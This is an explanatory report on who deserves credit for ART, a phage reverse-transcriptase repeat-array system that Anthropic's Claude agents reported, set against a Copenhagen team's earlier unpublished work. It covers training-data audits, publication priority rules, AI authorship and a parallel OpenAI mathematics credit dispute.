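| Check the account type and the history of its training setting | Mestre's team and Anthropic | A business account, or a refusal throughout, would nearly rule out training on the chats |
| Search Mythos 5's training data for the team's text | An outside auditor | A match would prove exposure but not influence; no match would be strong evidence against both |
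| See whether the model finds the team's private text unusually easy to predict | Anthropic or an auditor, with the team's files | A clear effect would suggest exposure; no effect would mean little |
| Repeat the search with a model that can't have seen the chats | Anyone with the DNA database and enough computing power | Success would show that the chats weren't needed; failure would be ambiguous |

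The account history is the best place to start because checking it takes almost no effort. Mestre can see his current setting, but Anthropic is more likely to have a record of when it changed. He works in Denmark, where EU data protection law lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them and why. The company normally has a month to answer. Conversations tied to a named account are generally personal data, though a phage genome is not.

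An audit of the training data would be the most decisive test. ART's DNA sequence would be a poor search term, because it would also turn up in public genomes. "Jumbotron" alone would return thousands of pages about stadium screens, but it should rarely appear near "reverse transcriptase" in text from before September 2026. Distinctive sentences from the dissertation drafts would be better still. The auditor should also search any text that earlier models wrote for use in training, since it could contain a paraphrase of the drafts even if the original chats were not in the training data.

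Testing the model itself is much less reliable, though it sounds easier. The test compares how well the model predicts passages that Mestre shared with how well it predicts similar passages that he never shared. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that even powerful versions of this test did only modestly better than chance in realistic conditions. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the tests identified the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

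Repeating the search wouldn't require anyone to trust Anthropic's records. Claude Opus 4.5 is a reasonable candidate, because its training data runs only to August 2025, around the time the consumer terms changed. The agents would have to work offline, or they would find the ART preprint. Opus 4.5 is weaker than Mythos 5, so it could miss the array simply because it is less capable. A current model from another company would be a closer match in ability, and it would be suitable if it had finished training before 23 September 2026 and nobody in Copenhagen had shared the same work with it.

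A smaller version would take little enough computing to run many times. Researchers could give an older model the stretch of DNA the agent saw, mixed with a few hundred stretches from beside other reverse transcriptases, and ask which ones deserve a closer look. If the older model regularly picked ART, nobody would need Mestre's chats to explain why an agent found it "spectacular". The chats might still have affected where the agent chose to look, and only the full search could test that.

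## Who has priority when the earlier work is unpublished?

Mestre's chats most likely played no part in Anthropic's find. If so, two teams found ART independently, and the Copenhagen team was probably first. But science usually gives priority to whoever makes a finding public first, which in this case was Anthropic. That rule can be harsh on people in Mestre's position, but the alternatives are mostly worse.

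### Why credit follows publication

The American sociologist Robert Merton, who spent years studying why scientists fight over who was first, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that scientists working independently had made similar discoveries thousands of times, sometimes almost simultaneously and sometimes years apart. He called these discoveries "multiples". He argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at a problem, somebody is almost bound to solve it. Two years earlier he had gone further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

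ART fits this account well. The DNA was in public databases, reverse transcriptases had become a popular subject, and several groups were looking for unusual ones.

If scientists often make the same discovery independently, they need a way to decide who gets the credit, and outsiders can check the date of publication. Crediting whoever publishes first also gives scientists a reason to share their findings. Merton argued in other work that scientists are rewarded largely with recognition, which they earn by sharing their findings so that others can test and use them.

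In the early 1770s, the English scientist Henry Cavendish worked out how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, but he never published the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. James Clerk Maxwell edited Cavendish's papers in 1879 and showed that Cavendish had been first, but physicists still call the relationship Coulomb's law.

Priority depends on agreement about what the discovery was, as well as on dates. Gross, in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, goes further, calling discovery "a retrospective social judgment" with no objective moment at which it happens. For ART, as for CRISPR, that judgment may come to depend on who explains the system's function.

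### The case against the rule

The main complaint is that the rule rewards speed over care. In the *eLife* editorial *Beyond scoops to best practices*, Marder (2017) describes researchers who rushed to publish a study without all the necessary controls because they feared being "scooped", or having another team publish the same result first.

There is good evidence for this from structural biology, where a shared database records how long each project took and how good the result was. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that scientists finished the most promising and competitive projects faster and produced lower-quality protein structures.

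Jin-Soo Kim, a gene-editing researcher, writes in *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* that being scooped can waste months or years of effort and ruin a career. The average penalty is smaller. Hill and Stein found that being scooped reduced a paper's citations by about 20%, less than scientists expected. But the teams they studied had nearly finished their work. A doctoral student who gives up on a chapter after reading someone else's preprint would lose far more.

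In the case of ART, the rule favoured a team that published a pattern without knowing its function over one that had apparently kept working on it. This may seem to reward haste, but other biologists have been able to study ART since September only because Anthropic published it.

### What counts as making a finding public

A conference talk is a weak form of disclosure because the lasting record may be only a title and a short abstract. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* mentions a common worry that a listener will use the findings and publish first. If Mestre had shown the array in a talk, the audience could confirm that his team knew about it, but most biologists wouldn't treat the talk as a publication.

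Unlike a draft, a thesis counts toward priority once the university makes it available, even if hardly anyone reads it. Danish doctoral defences are open to the public, so Mestre's findings may become public at the defence, unless the university agrees to keep part of the dissertation confidential temporarily.

The genome of the *Staphylococcus* phage in Anthropic's study, including the array, was already public, but depositing a genome doesn't give anyone priority for every pattern in it. The depositor would have a decent claim to ART only if they noted the array in the database entry and connected it with the two genes.

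Preprints are the usual way to claim priority quickly. A server such as bioRxiv gives each paper a date and a permanent identifier. Physicists have used preprints this way for decades. Paul Ginsparg, who helped launch the physics server arXiv in 1991, said that scooping can't happen there because postings "are accepted as date-stamped priority claims", according to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO, 2021).

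Biologists adopted preprints later, partly because many journals followed a rule that the *New England Journal of Medicine* introduced in 1969. *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission* explains that these journals refused material that had already appeared elsewhere. Most have since relaxed the rule. *Preprinting Microbiology* lists *Science*, *Nature* and Cell Press among those that generally allow authors to post a preprint first.

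Anthropic first released its preprint on its own website. This is weaker evidence of the release date than a posting on an independent server, because a company can change its own pages. But news organisations reported the announcement the same day, so nobody could seriously dispute the date.

A journal paper adds peer review, but it may appear long after the work is done. Virginijus Šikšnys submitted his paper on the CRISPR enzyme Cas9 before Doudna and Charpentier submitted theirs, but it came out more than two months after theirs, and he did not share their Nobel Prize.

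Typing a result into Claude isn't disclosure, because other scientists can't read it. Telling another scientist privately isn't publication either, though it can oblige that scientist to give credit. Someone who learns of an unpublished result in a conversation or an email can cite it as a "personal communication", normally with permission. Readers can't check such a citation, so it acknowledges the other person's work without giving them priority over a public paper.

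### Joint publication and protection for the team that comes second

Rivals who learn of each other's work before either has published can publish together. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay on natural selection, an idea Darwin had worked on for some 20 years without publishing. Darwin's friends arranged for Wallace's essay to be read at a scientific meeting along with extracts from Darwin's writings, including part of an 1857 letter. Darwin got credit for unpublished work only because Wallace had written to him instead of sending the essay straight to a journal.

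*Shunning the scoop* (Lynggaard, Littlefair and colleagues, 2022) describes a recent example that also involved the University of Copenhagen. Two teams discovered that they had done almost the same work on detecting animals from DNA in the air, and they published their papers side by side. Marder reports a growing number of such joint submissions at *eLife* and encourages them.

Joint publication is no longer possible for the first announcement of ART. The Copenhagen team could still use the policies that some journals have adopted to protect authors whom a rival has overtaken:

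| Journal or publisher | Which rival work the editors disregard | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| PLOS | Papers and preprints that appear after submission, and recent earlier ones | Up to six months before submission, or longer at the journal's discretion if the authors had posted a preprint |
| *eLife* | Papers and preprints from groups that worked at the same time | None fixed; "a few weeks or months" in Marder's editorial |
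| EMBO Press | Papers that appear after the authors submit or post a preprint | None stated |
| Review Commons, a review service for 17 journals | Rival work that appears after the authors post a preprint | Four months from that posting |

*Complementary Research*, from the non-profit publisher PLOS, sets out the first of these policies. PLOS also expects authors who publish second to cite the earlier paper, though they may stress that their own work was independent. *eLife* said in *Publishing in the time of COVID-19* that its protection also applies when the rival work is a preprint. EMBO Press extended its protection back to the day authors post a preprint, as reported in ASAPbio's *The EMBO Journal announces “extended scooping protection” for preprints* (2016).

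Under the PLOS policy, the Copenhagen team has until about 23 March 2027 to submit a paper without Anthropic's September preprint counting against it. The EMBO Press and Review Commons policies would help less, because their protection starts when authors post or submit their own work. But if the team posted a preprint now, those policies should protect the team's work against a later journal version of Anthropic's paper.

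The team would still need solid results, because PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* requires the second paper to be at least as rigorous as the first and excludes "preliminary placeholder studies". The team might therefore have to show that the array produces RNA, as Anthropic did, but it could use the same published data. The journal also accepts short "Discovery Reports" on early findings, which don't need to explain a mechanism and would suit ART quite well.

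Editors have a scientific reason for these policies as well as sympathy for researchers who were scooped. The journal's staff argued in *The importance of being second* (2018) that a result is more credible when two teams find it independently, and that this supports it better than a later replication study. The policies protect the second team's chance to publish but don't change who was first.

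### How patent law handles undisclosed work

Patent law gives even less protection to people who keep their work private. In most countries, including the United States since 2013, the first of two independent inventors to file an application normally gets the patent. Before 2013, American inventors could use laboratory notebooks to show that they had the idea first, which is why notebooks mattered in the long dispute over CRISPR patents. Today, private notes like Mestre's would generally not stop a later inventor from getting a patent unless they showed that the applicant had taken the idea from him.

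Inventors can also lose their own claim to a patent by disclosing their work publicly before filing. Europe generally does not allow a patent on something the inventor has already made public, while the United States allows a year after disclosure to file. Even a minor talk that biologists would never cite can matter. In one American case reproduced in IPAuthor's *Prosecution Insights*, the examiner told the inventors to put their earlier posters and talks on record.

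None of this determines who discovered ART. American courts don't allow patents on naturally occurring DNA, so a patent would have to cover something people made from ART, such as an editing tool.

### What each side would be owed

If Mestre's work stays unpublished, Anthropic would have priority for connecting the array and partner gene with the enzyme. Later authors would cite Yoon and colleagues for that connection and the older studies for the enzyme itself. They would not need to cite Mestre, because he would have no published work on it to cite. They could mention his account as a courtesy, and historians might eventually accept it, as they did with Cavendish.

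If Mestre published his work, Anthropic would still have been first to make ART public, and he would have to cite its preprint. But if his dated records from before the search showed the array, enzyme and partner gene as one system, biologists should recognise that his team found ART independently and earlier. Anthropic should then cite his paper in any later version of its own, and drop or correct the claim that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the system. Other authors should cite both papers.

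If Anthropic had been told of the work, credit would depend heavily on the details. Suppose one of its scientists had learned about the array from Mestre before the search and used that knowledge to direct the agents. The two finds would then not be independent. Mestre's team should get credit for noticing the system, and Anthropic for whatever it added, such as the RNA evidence. In that case, Anthropic should have asked permission to cite his unpublished results and probably offered a joint paper. Using the results without credit would be plagiarism by the usual standards of research, which cover ideas and results as well as wording.

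A vague acknowledgement would not be enough in that case. In their 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick wrote that they knew the general nature of unpublished results by Maurice Wilkins, Rosalind Franklin and their colleagues. Many historians think this wording greatly understated how much Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's data.

If Anthropic had heard from Mestre only after an agent reported the array, Claude's find would still be independent. The company could have announced it, as long as it didn't suggest that nobody had noticed the system before.

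There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic knew about Mestre's work before the announcement. If his chats influenced the model through training, Anthropic might owe him credit even if it did not know this at the time, and it should correct the paper once someone shows that they did.

Anthropic did know about his claim two weeks before the bioRxiv paper appeared. Assuming the paper is Anthropic's, a sentence noting that another group reported seeing the system would have been fair and would have done the company little harm. Anthropic had no strict duty to include one, since it couldn't check what the group had found.

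### Does a 21-hour search change the rule?

Priority has never depended on effort, so a search lasting less than a day can beat four years of study, even if that seems absurd. A scientist who gets lucky in an afternoon has the same claim as one who spent a decade on the problem. Comparing 21 hours with four years is also a little misleading, because the 21 hours leave out the laboratory work and everything that went into building the model, and Mestre's team was presumably doing other things during those four years.

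Fierce competition isn't new either. Some readers of James Watson's 1968 memoir about the race for the structure of DNA thought it described a new kind of scientist, but Merton disputed that.

AI makes it riskier to delay publication. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone else will publish your finding. If you kept it private for four years, you would still have an 81% chance of being first. If AI searches raised the yearly risk to 40%, that chance would fall to 13%. A team that finds an odd pattern and waits to publish until it understands the function is now taking a much bigger risk than it would have in 2022.

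The obvious response is to post preprints sooner. Most of the arguments for this predate AI agents but have since become stronger. EMBO encourages researchers to make their results public as soon as possible. Sara Monaco, the managing editor of Review Commons, argued in 2021 that a preprint is always an advantage in a priority dispute. If Mestre's team had posted even a few pages on the repeats in September 2025, it would have had priority, and Claude might have found the preprint in its literature search.

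Some young researchers fear that posting a preprint will get them scooped. *On the value of preprints* acknowledges that a laboratory with more resources could repeat an interesting experiment and publish it in a journal first. An AI company with its own laboratory is an extreme example of such a rival. But the company would then be following up a public paper that it ought to cite, and the original team would be in a far stronger position than Mestre is now. A more serious drawback is that journals and readers would have to deal with many more half-finished findings.

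Researchers can also register a finding with a date stamp while keeping the contents private. Scientists have done this for centuries: Galileo announced discoveries as anagrams that he could decode later, and the French Academy of Sciences accepted sealed letters. Today a researcher can run a file through a program that produces a short code, called a hash, and post the code publicly. Changing a single letter of the file would produce a different code, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it existed when the code was posted.

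Registering a hash would be a cheap way for a doctoral student to prove what the team knew, but it shouldn't give priority, because nobody else can learn anything from a hash. A company could also easily abuse the system by having its agents register thousands of guesses about which genes work together, then revealing only the correct ones. A registry that opened every file after a year or so would mostly prevent this, since everyone could see the wrong guesses too.

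The best argument for keeping the rule is that second papers are still valuable. *Strength in numbers* (2020), an editorial in *Nature Communications*, argues that science is most clearly robust when independent investigations reach similar conclusions. Such support could be especially useful for a discovery by an AI system, because many biologists are inclined to distrust it. Scientists would also have less reason to share their work if private work could earn priority.

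So the rule should probably stay, but journals could do more for the people it hurts. A six-month limit is reasonable when rival teams work at about the same speed, but rather short if one company can publish dozens of candidate systems in a few months, each of which may scoop a student who is years into a project. Editors could give more time to authors who have dated records of their work from before the rival's preprint. PLOS already lets its journals extend the limit for authors who posted their own preprint, and journals could reasonably give some weight to a registered draft too.

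## How to divide credit between a model, its operators and earlier researchers

Publishing first gives Anthropic priority over the Copenhagen team, but it doesn't settle who at Anthropic earned the credit, or whether some belongs to Claude. A fair division would credit an agent with noticing the array, the six human authors with setting up the search and testing the result, and earlier biologists with finding the enzyme. Anthropic's technical report is fairly close to this, but the company's publicity gave Claude too much credit.

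### "Claude discovers", in a paper by six people

Anthropic and the press have described the work in different terms. The announcement's headline begins "Claude discovers", and the technical report's title begins "Autonomous AI agents discover", although all six of its authors are human. Dario Amodei called ART a "Claude-led discovery" on X and elsewhere wrote that Claude had found it "mostly, though not entirely". In the later version of its web page, Anthropic gave the chapter on ART the milder title "Claude finds ART". Reuters was milder still, writing in its headline that Claude had "helped discover" the system.

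The most modest account of the AI's role appeared in China, where 张 reported Anthropic as saying that the AI only retrieved data, screened candidates and organised hypotheses. The word "only" may be the reporter's. The AI did do these things, though the list may be incomplete.

Yoon and colleagues distinguish their work from Claude's quite clearly in their abstract, where "we" deployed the agents and Claude "identified the ART family by directly examining its DNA sequences". The title loses this distinction by leaving out the people.

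Scientists usually have an incentive to exaggerate their own part in a discovery. Here, all six authors work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits when Claude is called a discoverer, so they have an incentive to understate their part. Statements that people did very little therefore deserve more scepticism than they would in an ordinary paper.

One such statement was wrong because Anthropic's scientists, who contributed the prompt and the laboratory work, also directed a second phase of analysis after the agents had filed their reports.

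### What people contributed to the search

An agent had reported the array before the second phase began, but the paper also required decisions about which viruses to compare and which published data to reanalyse. Anthropic says humans made those decisions.

The authors were also unusually well qualified to set up the search. Four of the six are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein pointed out in the CNN report that Recul cites. He presumably meant Peter Yoon, Januka Athukoralage, Nicholas Perry and Matthew Durrant. Of the other two, Emmanuel Ameisen studies the internal workings of language models and Eric Kauderer-Abrams leads Anthropic's life sciences work.

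Yoon had searched for ancestors of the CRISPR enzyme Cas13 by comparing protein structures. Athukoralage had helped discover enzymes that switch off one type of CRISPR defence, including one that viruses use against it. Durrant and Perry were lead authors of a 2024 paper in *Nature* on "bridge RNAs". They had studied a family of mobile DNA elements that each carry the gene for an enzyme that inserts the element into a genome. They found that non-coding DNA next to this gene produces an RNA that guides the enzyme to its target. Researchers can change that RNA's sequence to choose a new target.

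Two of the authors had already found a programmable system by looking at the non-coding DNA beside a known enzyme, the same kind of place where the agent found ART's array. That experience probably influenced how they designed the project.

The operators' most visible contribution was choosing the enzyme family. One rough way to measure it is to count how many times you must halve the database to reach a single protein cluster. Starting from 1.9 billion, it takes about 31 halvings. Naming reverse transcriptases leaves about 200,000 clusters, which accounts for 13 halvings, and the agents' search accounts for the other 18. Credit doesn't really work like this, since the choice was obvious to specialists and some other families might have produced an equally good find. But the calculation does show that a one-line instruction can greatly narrow a search.

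Yoon and colleagues ran Claude in what they call an "autonomous harness", the software that hands out tasks and lets agents review each other's work. ART came from a side investigation, so the agents might have missed it if the harness had kept each of them on its assigned task. Whoever decided to let the agents open new tasks deserves some credit, as do the many biologists who collected the samples and sequenced the DNA in the database.

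The prompt's contribution is harder to judge. 张 describes the prompt as a request to search large amounts of DNA for new reverse transcriptases worth attention. If that was all, the agents had to decide what was worth attention, and Claude judged that a repeat array qualified. If the full instructions also mentioned repeats, non-coding RNA or CRISPR, the authors had partly described the answer in advance. The exact wording is therefore more useful for dividing credit than any general statement about autonomy.

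Finkelstein also called the agents' contribution "grunt work", but routine work can lead to a find that deserves credit. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, was checking paper charts from a new radio telescope when she noticed what she called a bit of "scruff", which turned out to be the signal of the first known pulsar. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed the telescope and the survey. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1974, but she did not. Many scientists think that was unjust, because recognising that one odd mark mattered took more than routine chart reading.

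By the same reasoning, Anthropic's biologists deserve credit for the survey, and the agent deserves credit for noticing the array. Amodei's "mostly, though not entirely" fairly describes how the array was found, but it gives Claude too much credit for the whole project, which included the laboratory work and the second phase of analysis.

### Why Claude can't be an author

Credit for an observation is different from authorship. Thousands of medical and biological journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data and their interpretation, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for the work.

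Claude arguably meets the first condition for ART and could easily meet the second, but it fails the last two. An author who is accountable for a paper has to respond if someone finds a mistake years later, and may lose their reputation or job over it. A model can reply to a critic, but nobody can hold it accountable, and its maker may have withdrawn it by then.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, reached the same conclusion in 2023. It added that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. *Nature* and *Science* also rule out AI authors.

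Before these rules, researchers occasionally listed machines as authors. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has for decades named his computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. In late 2022 a preprint about ChatGPT's performance on American medical licensing exams listed ChatGPT among its authors, but the version a journal published a few months later did not.

Journal rules require authors to disclose what an AI did. Under the ICMJE's guidance, authors describe help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data or analysis in the methods section. *Science* at first banned AI-written text, then relaxed its rule in late 2023 and now asks authors to name the tool and supply the prompts. Anthropic's technical report already provides much more detail than most papers do, including an account of sessions, tokens and the two phases. These rules won't formally bind the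 company until it submits the report to a journal.

Authorship rules are strictest about mistakes. Human authors answer for everything in a paper, including the parts that an AI wrote, and they must make sure the paper credits its sources properly. If the agent's literature search missed a published description of the array, the six authors would have to correct the record. They couldn't reasonably reply that Claude had looked and found nothing. Perry and Durrant, as the corresponding authors, would receive the complaint.

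The credit due to the people who trained Mythos 5 is harder to decide. Journals don't list a microscope's manufacturer as an author, and by that standard the developers of a general-purpose model would get a mention in the methods section. But the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, so scientists sometimes reward the makers of a tool above its users. Anthropic says one team both trains Claude in biology and works on the experiments. Anyone who trained the model to recognise unusual genetic systems has a better claim to credit than a microscope maker.

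### What researchers are owed for work a model learned from

Scientists cite earlier papers partly because they used them and partly because readers need them to judge what is new. With a language model, it is very hard to trace which papers were used. Training blends millions of documents into one set of numbers, and the model can't reliably identify which documents led to an idea. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic developed a way to estimate which training passages had most affected a model's answer, but the estimates are approximate and take a lot of computation. In larger models, the most influential passages often shared only a theme with the answer, so they don't help much in deciding whom to cite.

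The second reason for citing doesn't depend on what the model read, because anyone can compare a result with the published literature and identify the closest earlier work. So the authors should cite that work whether Claude learned from it, found it during the search or never saw it.

For ART, this clearly includes the studies that first identified the enzyme. A paper that proposes a new family of reverse transcriptases should also normally cite the main classifications of bacterial ones, including the 2022 classification on which Mestre was lead author. The dispute over his private chats should not distract from his published work, which the model very probably did learn from.

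Not knowing where an idea came from is a weak excuse for humans too. In 1976 an American judge found that George Harrison had unknowingly copied an older song in "My Sweet Lord", and still held him liable. That was a copyright case, and citation rules are looser, but scientists who discover that they have unknowingly repeated a published idea are generally expected to add the reference.

Most of what a model learns from is too remote from any one result to cite. Mythos 5 needed thousands of papers to learn what a reverse transcriptase is, just as a biologist needs textbooks, and nobody cites textbooks for that. One difference is that a company sells access to the model. Researchers may have a good argument that they should be paid for training data, but citing more of their papers wouldn't get them paid.

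### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematicians had a larger argument about credit two weeks before ART. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* mentions a mathematician who accused OpenAI's models of using some of his work without credit. He is almost certainly Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, though "accused" is a little strong. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that he questioned whether his material had influenced the model but did not say that it had.

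The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Buckmaster had been working privately for about a year on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They used Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and other models. The Pioneer dates their main results to 15 August and their first machine-checked proof to 22 August. They were still turning the machine's arguments into readable papers when OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and had its proof in 88 hours.

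Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Alpöge and rushed to pursue the same approach. He also pointed out that the two had put drafts and arguments into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI's first reply was less absolute than Anthropic's denial about ART. The company said it had not accessed the pair's user data but could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

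OpenAI later said an investigation had found that the pair's previous two months of Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. Those two months would cover the most important period, that of their August results, but they leave out most of a year-long project. OpenAI had not published the evidence behind the investigation or the agents' full logs.

The two sides also disagreed about how similar the proofs were. Sam Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said that its model had solved the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes, by totally different means. But Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes followed a method similar to the pair's. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone copied, because both efforts could have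 taken the method, called forcing, from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are owed a prominent citation whatever happened to Buckmaster's drafts.

OpenAI also admitted that it began after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of the prize problems. Even without any mathematics, such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. Reference lists have no place for rumours, but a paper could credit them in its acknowledgements. Nothing suggests that a rumour prompted the ART search, which covered a whole enzyme family rather than targeting a particular system.

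Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge's credit for Alpöge's own work, and says that the job complicated any authorship on OpenAI's separate proof. Under rules like the ICMJE's, someone's employer is no reason to leave them off a paper if they qualify as an author. But someone who contributed nothing to OpenAI's proof would have no claim to be an author of it, so whether Alpöge should have been an author depends on what the joint paper would have contained.

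Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration on 11 September complaining that the race between AI companies rewards fast announcements over readable arguments, attribution and careful review. The Leiden Declaration, published in June and then endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, had already called for disclosure, human responsibility and proper attribution.

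OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said that OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to understand the new results. This creates a role for people who neither had the idea nor ran the model. The role would suit ART quite well, since the agent's report on the array was also raw material that needed specialists. The Copenhagen team would have been a natural choice of shepherd if Anthropic had known about its work.

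### Authors who verify an AI's ideas

Authors can also share credit with a model by saying that the ideas were not their own. For example, three computer scientists might publish a proof and state that a model supplied all the main ideas and that they only checked the argument and made it readable.

By tradition, credit for a theorem goes to the people who thought of the proof. These three would be putting their names on a paper whose main ideas, they state, were not theirs. This would be defensible, because somebody has to vouch for the argument, and their statement would keep readers from giving them too much credit. But an author's name would then mean only that the person vouches for the proof, and readers would have to look further to learn who thought of it.

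A journal or conference could ask such authors to explain the work in person. That would be a better test than asking where the idea came from, because a committee can check whether the authors understand the work. Anthropic's biologists would pass easily, since they know more about systems like ART than almost anyone and did the laboratory work themselves. The test would be less useful in the dispute with Mestre, because it doesn't address whether people who had the same idea earlier deserve credit.

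Mathematicians reporting a proof also have an easier job than Anthropic's biologists. Readers can check a proof by reading it, so little depends on how the mathematicians found it. For ART, the claim that an AI noticed the array by itself is one of the main results, so an inaccurate account of who did what would be a scientific error as well as a discourtesy.

### A contribution statement for ART

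Biology journals often print a short statement of what each author did. One for ART, based on what Anthropic and Mestre have said in public, might read:

Earlier researchers identified the reverse transcriptase. The paper's authors chose reverse transcriptases as the subject, set up the agents' software and wrote the initial prompt, which we reproduce in full. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then searched the database for 21.5 hours without human intervention. One agent noticed the repeat array, searched the literature and proposed that the array, the enzyme and a partner gene form a system. The authors reviewed the agents' reports, chose ART for further study, directed the later analysis and did all the laboratory work. Claude wrote and ran the code for that analysis. A group at the University of Copenhagen has said it knew of the repeats by September 2025, but we have not seen its data.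 All the authors work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and take responsibility for the whole paper.

The statement would also need each author's individual role and a sentence on how much of the text Claude wrote.

Anthropic could accept most of this statement, since it comes largely from the company's own report. It would probably object to the sentence about Copenhagen, arguing that a paper shouldn't include a claim its authors can't check. That worry is reasonable, but the sentence only records what someone has said, and omitting it would give readers a less accurate picture. The company's publicity staff might also dislike that the statement doesn't mention Claude until the third sentence.

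Mestre would probably object most to "without human intervention". The phrase is accurate for those 21.5 hours, but he argues that people had already defined the problem and prepared the data, so he might want the statement to say that the protein clusters existed before the search began. He would also want firmer wording than "has said", which dated drafts would justify. The statement doesn't call Claude's find independent, because Mestre would dispute the word and Anthropic has not yet published evidence that would let outsiders check whether it applies.

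Finkelstein might want the statement to include the authors' experience with similar systems, and Harrington would probably prefer "candidate system" to "system". Both changes would improve the statement, and the only drawback for Anthropic would be a less striking headline.

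## What a lab should check before it announces a discovery

Scientists rely on Anthropic to have searched properly for earlier work, however they divide the credit for ART. Anthropic did search, and no critic appears to have produced a publication that it missed. But most of the checks it is known to have made could find only published work, and Mestre's was unpublished. Anthropic would probably have learned of it by emailing a few specialists in confidence, which would have taken a week or two.

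### What Anthropic checked

张 reports that the agent did the first check itself. It compared the parts with known families, which could show whether they resembled anything biologists had already named, and searched the literature, which could show whether anyone had written about the combination.

Anthropic's scientists reviewed the report, and Feng Zhang read the preprint before the announcement. Zhang was a good choice because his laboratory was among those that identified the defence-associated reverse transcriptases in 2020. Alex Gao, who led that work there, now runs the Stanford team that studies DRT3. But Zhang was only one reader, and calling the find intriguing doesn't mean he had searched for precedents.

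Another weakness is that the same model, Mythos 5, noticed the array, searched for earlier reports of it and reviewed the work. If one copy missed a term that another group used, a second copy was likely to miss it too. An agent told to find new systems may also stop searching for precedents too early, because each one it finds removes a candidate from its list.

Anthropic had checked an earlier biology project more thoroughly in some respects. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), published five weeks before the ART announcement, describes how Claude designed small proteins to stick to 15 target proteins. Anthropic required Claude to check that its designs were original, and included two targets from a recent competition so that Claude couldn't simply draw on successes recorded in its training data or online. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist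 Bioscience, made and tested the designs, and 354 of the 1,320 designs worked. Anthropic then released the prompts and the data.

Novelty is much easier to check for a designed protein than for a discovery like ART. A program can quickly search the databases for similar proteins, and if it finds none, the design is probably original. ART was found in a database, so its sequence was already there. Only the observation about it could be new, and someone may have recorded the same observation earlier in a footnote, a spreadsheet or a private draft.

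### The nearest published systems

Several published systems share some of ART's parts:

| System | What it shares with ART | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme alone, from earlier studies | The same reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage | Anthropic knows of no report that connects it with the array and partner gene |
| CRISPR systems with a reverse transcriptase | An enzyme of this type near a repeat array | They carry cas genes, and the array stores pieces of past invaders |
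| Diversity-generating retroelements | A reverse transcriptase, repeated DNA and often a small partner protein, in some phages | Usually two copies of the repeat, and a known purpose |
| Retrons | A reverse transcriptase, a non-coding RNA and usually a partner protein | One RNA instead of a varied set |
| DRT3 | Reverse transcriptases beside a non-coding RNA | A bacterial defence that makes repetitive DNA but has no such array in its genome |

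Diversity-generating retroelements deserve a closer look because they have been known in phages since 2002. Jeffery Miller's laboratory in Los Angeles found the first one in a phage that infects *Bordetella*, the group of bacteria that includes the cause of whooping cough. The retroelement's enzyme makes an error-filled copy of one repeat, and the copy replaces a matching stretch in the gene for the protein that the phage uses to attach to bacteria. Some of the altered phages can then attach to new hosts. Confusion with ART is unlikely because ART has up to 21 copies of its repeat, although the two look a little alike on a genome map, each with an enzyme, repeats and a small extra gene.

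According to Bot Mutiny, Dario Amodei acknowledged a similar Stanford system, but it isn't clear which one he meant. The most likely candidate is DRT3. Deng, Lee and colleagues described it in *Protein-templated synthesis of dinucleotide repeat DNA by an antiphage reverse transcriptase*, published in *Science* in April 2026, five months before Anthropic's announcement. The team also deposited DNA for producing DRT3 with Addgene, a non-profit repository, so other laboratories can order it and test the result.

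The other possibility is a finding from 2016, when Andrew Fire's laboratory at Stanford and its collaborators showed that a reverse transcriptase attached to a CRISPR protein can help a bacterium store pieces of RNA in its CRISPR array. That system is closer to ART in layout, but Amodei was more likely thinking of a recent result.

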